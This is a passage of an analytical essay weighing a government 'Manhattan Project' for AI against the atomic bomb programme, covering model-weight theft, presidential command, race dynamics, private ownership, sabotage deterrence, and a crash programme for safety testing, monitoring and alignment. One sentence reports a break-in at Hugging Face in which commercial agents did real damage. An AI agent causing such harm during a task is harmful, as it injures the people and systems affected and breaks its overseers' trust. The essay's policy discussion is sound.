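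But a merged project might settle too early on one approach, as the wartime researchers did with the centrifuge. It would also have one management, whose mistakes would affect the whole national effort, and it might have no domestic competitors to overtake it if it were badly run, as a company would. The Manhattan Project pursued three production methods at once partly to reduce such risks. A state AI project could also keep rival teams, but it would then lose some of the savings from pooling.

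Priority powers would help most with electricity and construction. A DX rating could move a data centre to the front of the queue for turbines and transformers, but displaced buyers would wait longer. For chips, a rating would mostly shift supply from one user to another. The government wouldn't need to merge the companies to use these powers, since it gave priority ratings to 18 private supply contracts during Operation Warp Speed.

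### Security, command and rivals

Aschenbrenner's main reason for a state project is to prevent theft rather than to gain speed. Everything a trained model has learned is in its weights, a set of numbers that someone can copy as a file. He argues that no private company could protect this file if Chinese intelligence made stealing it a top priority. The government could vet and monitor researchers, restrict their freedom to leave, put them in secure buildings and guard the data centres. He thinks security alone may make a state project necessary.

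The atomic record supports the worry about theft but not his confidence in the government. Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the implosion bomb while working at an Army laboratory. The Soviet Union still needed uranium and reactors, so it took another four years to test a bomb. A thief with a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it, so a similar leak could be far more damaging. Intelligence agencies could give private companies much of the protection a state project would have, but the strictest measures, such as limits on leaving a job, would be hard to apply without something close to a state project.

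His second argument is that if superintelligence becomes the most powerful weapon in the world, a chief executive or a non-profit board should not control it, any more than they should control a nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and the separation of powers have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, while AI companies' special governance arrangements failed the first time they were tested.

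Gibbons agrees that a few executives make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people, but her account of nuclear command makes government control a less reassuring alternative. The American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and some members of Congress want to limit that authority. A state AI project could move power from several executives to one president. Aschenbrenner proposes that the Senate confirm the project's leading officials and suggests that Congress, unlike in the 1940s, should know about the project. It is unclear whether these checks would work at the speed he expects AI to advance.

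The third argument is that a single project could slow down when it needed to. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can delay a training run by three months for safety tests and stay ahead. If five companies are within a month of one another, any of them that waits three months falls to last place. Merging them would leave only foreign rivals. Aschenbrenner calls such a delay spending some of the lead, though he isn't confident that the government would handle it well. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work, but only for weeks.

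Supporters also expect China to mount its own effort. Clayton gave this reason in October 2026, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Aschenbrenner wants the United States to pool its work with allies, as Roosevelt and Churchill did for the bomb in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Under his plan, other countries would receive the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence.

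Commentators disagree about how much of this fear rests on evidence about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear's spread partly to technology leaders, investors and research groups close to the Biden administration. Their interests don't make the claim false, but Belfield and Ruhl point out that the United States kept racing Germany after Germany had decided not to build a bomb. Washington would therefore need good intelligence about China's programme before and after it committed itself.

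### A race without a finish line

The Manhattan Project had an obvious test of success in July 1945. A state AI project would have no equivalent, because people who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about whether a system meets it. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects to treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single winner. Bennett School (2026) suggests that people may have confused rivalry between companies with rivalry between countries. The leading companies are competing for market share, but countries can all gain from better technology.

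This objection would fail if AI could improve itself fast enough. The first country to reach that point might turn a lead of a few months into one that its rivals could never close. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate suggests that the feedback from self-improvement is too weak for this, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule it out. Anyone who justifies a crash project by the need to reach that point first therefore has to show that it exists.

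The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies also use the race comparison politically, invoking the Manhattan Project and Apollo to make any limit on their power look unpatriotic. Both comparisons flatter the companies, because the government owned the bomb and the Moon rockets and decided how to use them.

### Private ownership

In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) thinks the main difference between AI and the bomb is political economy. The government created the atomic project, whereas AI grew out of search engines and online advertising. In his *Financial Times* article, translated in the newspaper *Al Bayan*, he adds that technology companies at first paid for AI from their own cash but now depend on Wall Street. When their chief executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation, people suspect them of wanting to protect their market position.

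AI development would be harder to stop than the Manhattan Project. Tooze cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash. The project spent $16 million in 1942, while AI capital spending reached 2.3% of GDP in 2026. A president who wanted to halt AI development would have to consider the effect on pension funds, bondholders and a good part of economic growth.

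A state-owned AI project would have no shareholders, but it might still be hard to stop. Los Alamos kept building the bomb after Germany surrendered in May 1945, although the project had begun out of fear of a German bomb. Tooze also cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. The Manhattan Project accounted for less than 1% of that. Much of the rest went to private contractors, who worked to keep the government alarmed. If a state AI project relied on contracts with AI companies, as Aschenbrenner suggests, those companies could have the same incentive.

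Private ownership also makes a takeover expensive. OpenAI was seeking money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Buying the company at that price would cost

$1.4 trillion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 4.4% of GDP

or eleven times the Manhattan Project's peak share, before the government had paid for a single new chip. Contracts and priority powers are therefore much more plausible than nationalisation. The companies could also refuse terms that interfered with their other customers, at least until Congress gave the government power to compel them.

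### A weapon or a general tool

Most technologies with military uses were developed without a Manhattan Project. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but private companies make most of these goods and sell them to everyone. Governments usually keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear bombs are unusual because the state controls nearly the whole supply chain and is the only lawful customer. If AI is more like electricity, the government can buy it from private suppliers, combine it with secret data and tools, and protect only the result.

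The electricity comparison fails on theft because an AI model, unlike a power station, can be stolen by copying a file, which would save a rival most of the cost of developing it. The break-in at Hugging Face also showed that commercial agents can do real damage without any secret military data. However, stolen weights go out of date as new models appear, and the thief still needs many chips. How much of the industry the government needs to control therefore depends on how dangerous a model is by itself and how long it stays ahead.

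Wide commercial use creates another problem that nuclear weapons never posed. Gibbons stresses that malicious people can use an AI model to cause harm after a company releases it to the public. A state project could restrict access to its own models, but it could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to flourish after an initial period of military priority. His example is Boeing, which built the B-29 and later jet bombers for the military, then used the technology in the 707 airliner. The B-29, which cost more than the Manhattan Project, also shows that the government can run a huge weapons programme through a private manufacturer. But Boeing had no 707 customers to lose while it was working on bombers, whereas AI developers already have customers and about $135 billion of annualised revenue, which pays for much of their computing. If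 a state project cut off those sales, the government would also have to replace the income.

### Readiness and secrecy

The first of Martin and Halina's five differences is that physicists had done the hard science before the Manhattan Project began, so that, in Levin and Maas's terms, the project started on the runway. Nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to the theory of fission in 1942, but the contrast is weaker than when they wrote, because developers have since found that larger training runs reliably produce more capable models. The atomic scientists also still had major discoveries to make, including the plutonium problem that nearly ruined Hanford's contribution to the war. The cases differ in that the physicists could calculate in advance how much material they needed, while AI researchers cannot calculate how much computing AGI will take.

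Secrecy is another drawback. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* calls for an open international effort instead, warning that a state project would replace open inquiry with national rivalry. The atomic programmes support this concern. German physicists never discovered that their graphite measurement was wrong, whereas the British learned of the same mistake from their American partners. AI companies already keep their most valuable methods secret, and merging them into a state project would let their researchers share what they know, but it would also cut them off from university researchers, who have long provided ideas and criticism.

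### Provoking rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be dangerous because China would not wait for it to succeed. A government that saw a rival about to gain permanent superiority would have good reason to sabotage the work, first by hacking and in the extreme case by attacking data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter any country from racing for a monopoly.

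A single training site of the kind Berg and Ho considered would use more electricity than New York, so it would be impossible to hide and an obvious target. Spreading the chips over many sites would make the project harder to destroy but might make training less efficient.

The threat works only if governments can tell how close a rival is. In the 1940s Groves could not judge German progress even after British intelligence had concluded that it was negligible. Satellites can detect data centres but not improvements in algorithms, so a government might strike too early or notice a rival's progress too late. An attack could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

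Avoiding a state project might reduce the danger but would not remove it, because private companies could provoke the same reaction if they came close to superintelligence. Chinese leaders can interpret a private data centre as a business venture, but they would find it much harder to see a merged, guarded national project that way. An American government that wants rivals to hold back would have to promise not to use AI against them. Aschenbrenner also recommends such an offer, which is easier to believe before a crash programme begins.

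### A crash programme for AI safety

Some people want to mobilise resources to make AI safe rather than more capable. The economist Samuel Hammond called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in Politico in 2023. Whether money would help depends on how far researchers can divide the work, and AI safety includes several different problems.

Protecting model weights is the easiest task to divide. Separate teams can secure buildings, vet staff, redesign computer networks and look for weaknesses, mostly with methods that banks and intelligence agencies already know. Aschenbrenner wants the government to start early because he thinks this "security crash program" would take a couple of years. A tenfold increase in security spending would probably achieve a lot.

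Testing and monitoring are also fairly easy to divide. Hundreds of testers can look for dangerous behaviour in the same model at once, and a developer can assign more computers to watch its agents. More testers will find more faults, but they cannot prove that none remain.

Alignment is much harder to divide, at least for systems more capable than the people checking them. Researchers have not agreed on a list of sub-problems that would together solve it if each were solved. They can run experiments on today's models in hours or days, but cannot be sure the results will hold for later ones. Part of the work must therefore wait until those models exist, and by then developers may already be using them.

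OpenAI tried a small crash programme of this kind. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its two leaders resigned. The attempt ended too soon to test whether money can solve alignment, but it showed how easily a company can abandon a safety programme that competes with its products, which is the best argument for a public programme with its own budget.

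The money required is small by the standards of AI. If the 6% of research computing that Anthropic gave to safety in one week of July 2026 was typical, and the company was spending $24 billion a year on research and training, safety took

0.06 × $24 billion ≈ $1.4 billion a year

A tenfold rise would cost about $14 billion a year, or 0.05% of GDP. Anthropic could accommodate it only by devoting 60% of its research computing to safety. If the government paid, the cost as a share of GDP would be less than an eighth of the Manhattan Project's at its peak.

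Finding the people would be harder. The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% in eight months, partly because people moved from other work. At that rate it would rise tenfold in under three years and count as a mobilisation, but the company would soon run out of researchers to move. A sudden public programme would at first mostly hire from the same few companies and push up pay. Such hiring is a waste in most research surges, but here it would have one advantage, because every researcher who left capabilities work for safety would also slightly slow the growth of the problem.

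The plutonium bomb suggests that early spending could help even when the main difficulty is unknown. Scientists at Los Alamos found the fault in reactor-made plutonium in time because the government had already paid for the laboratory and the X-10 reactor. A safety programme could similarly train researchers, build secure test sites and gain access to unreleased models before anyone knows which failures will matter most. But the scientists at Los Alamos knew their bomb had failed a test before anyone used it. AI developers would need tests that reveal a comparable fault before deployment, and money can't guarantee they will find such tests.
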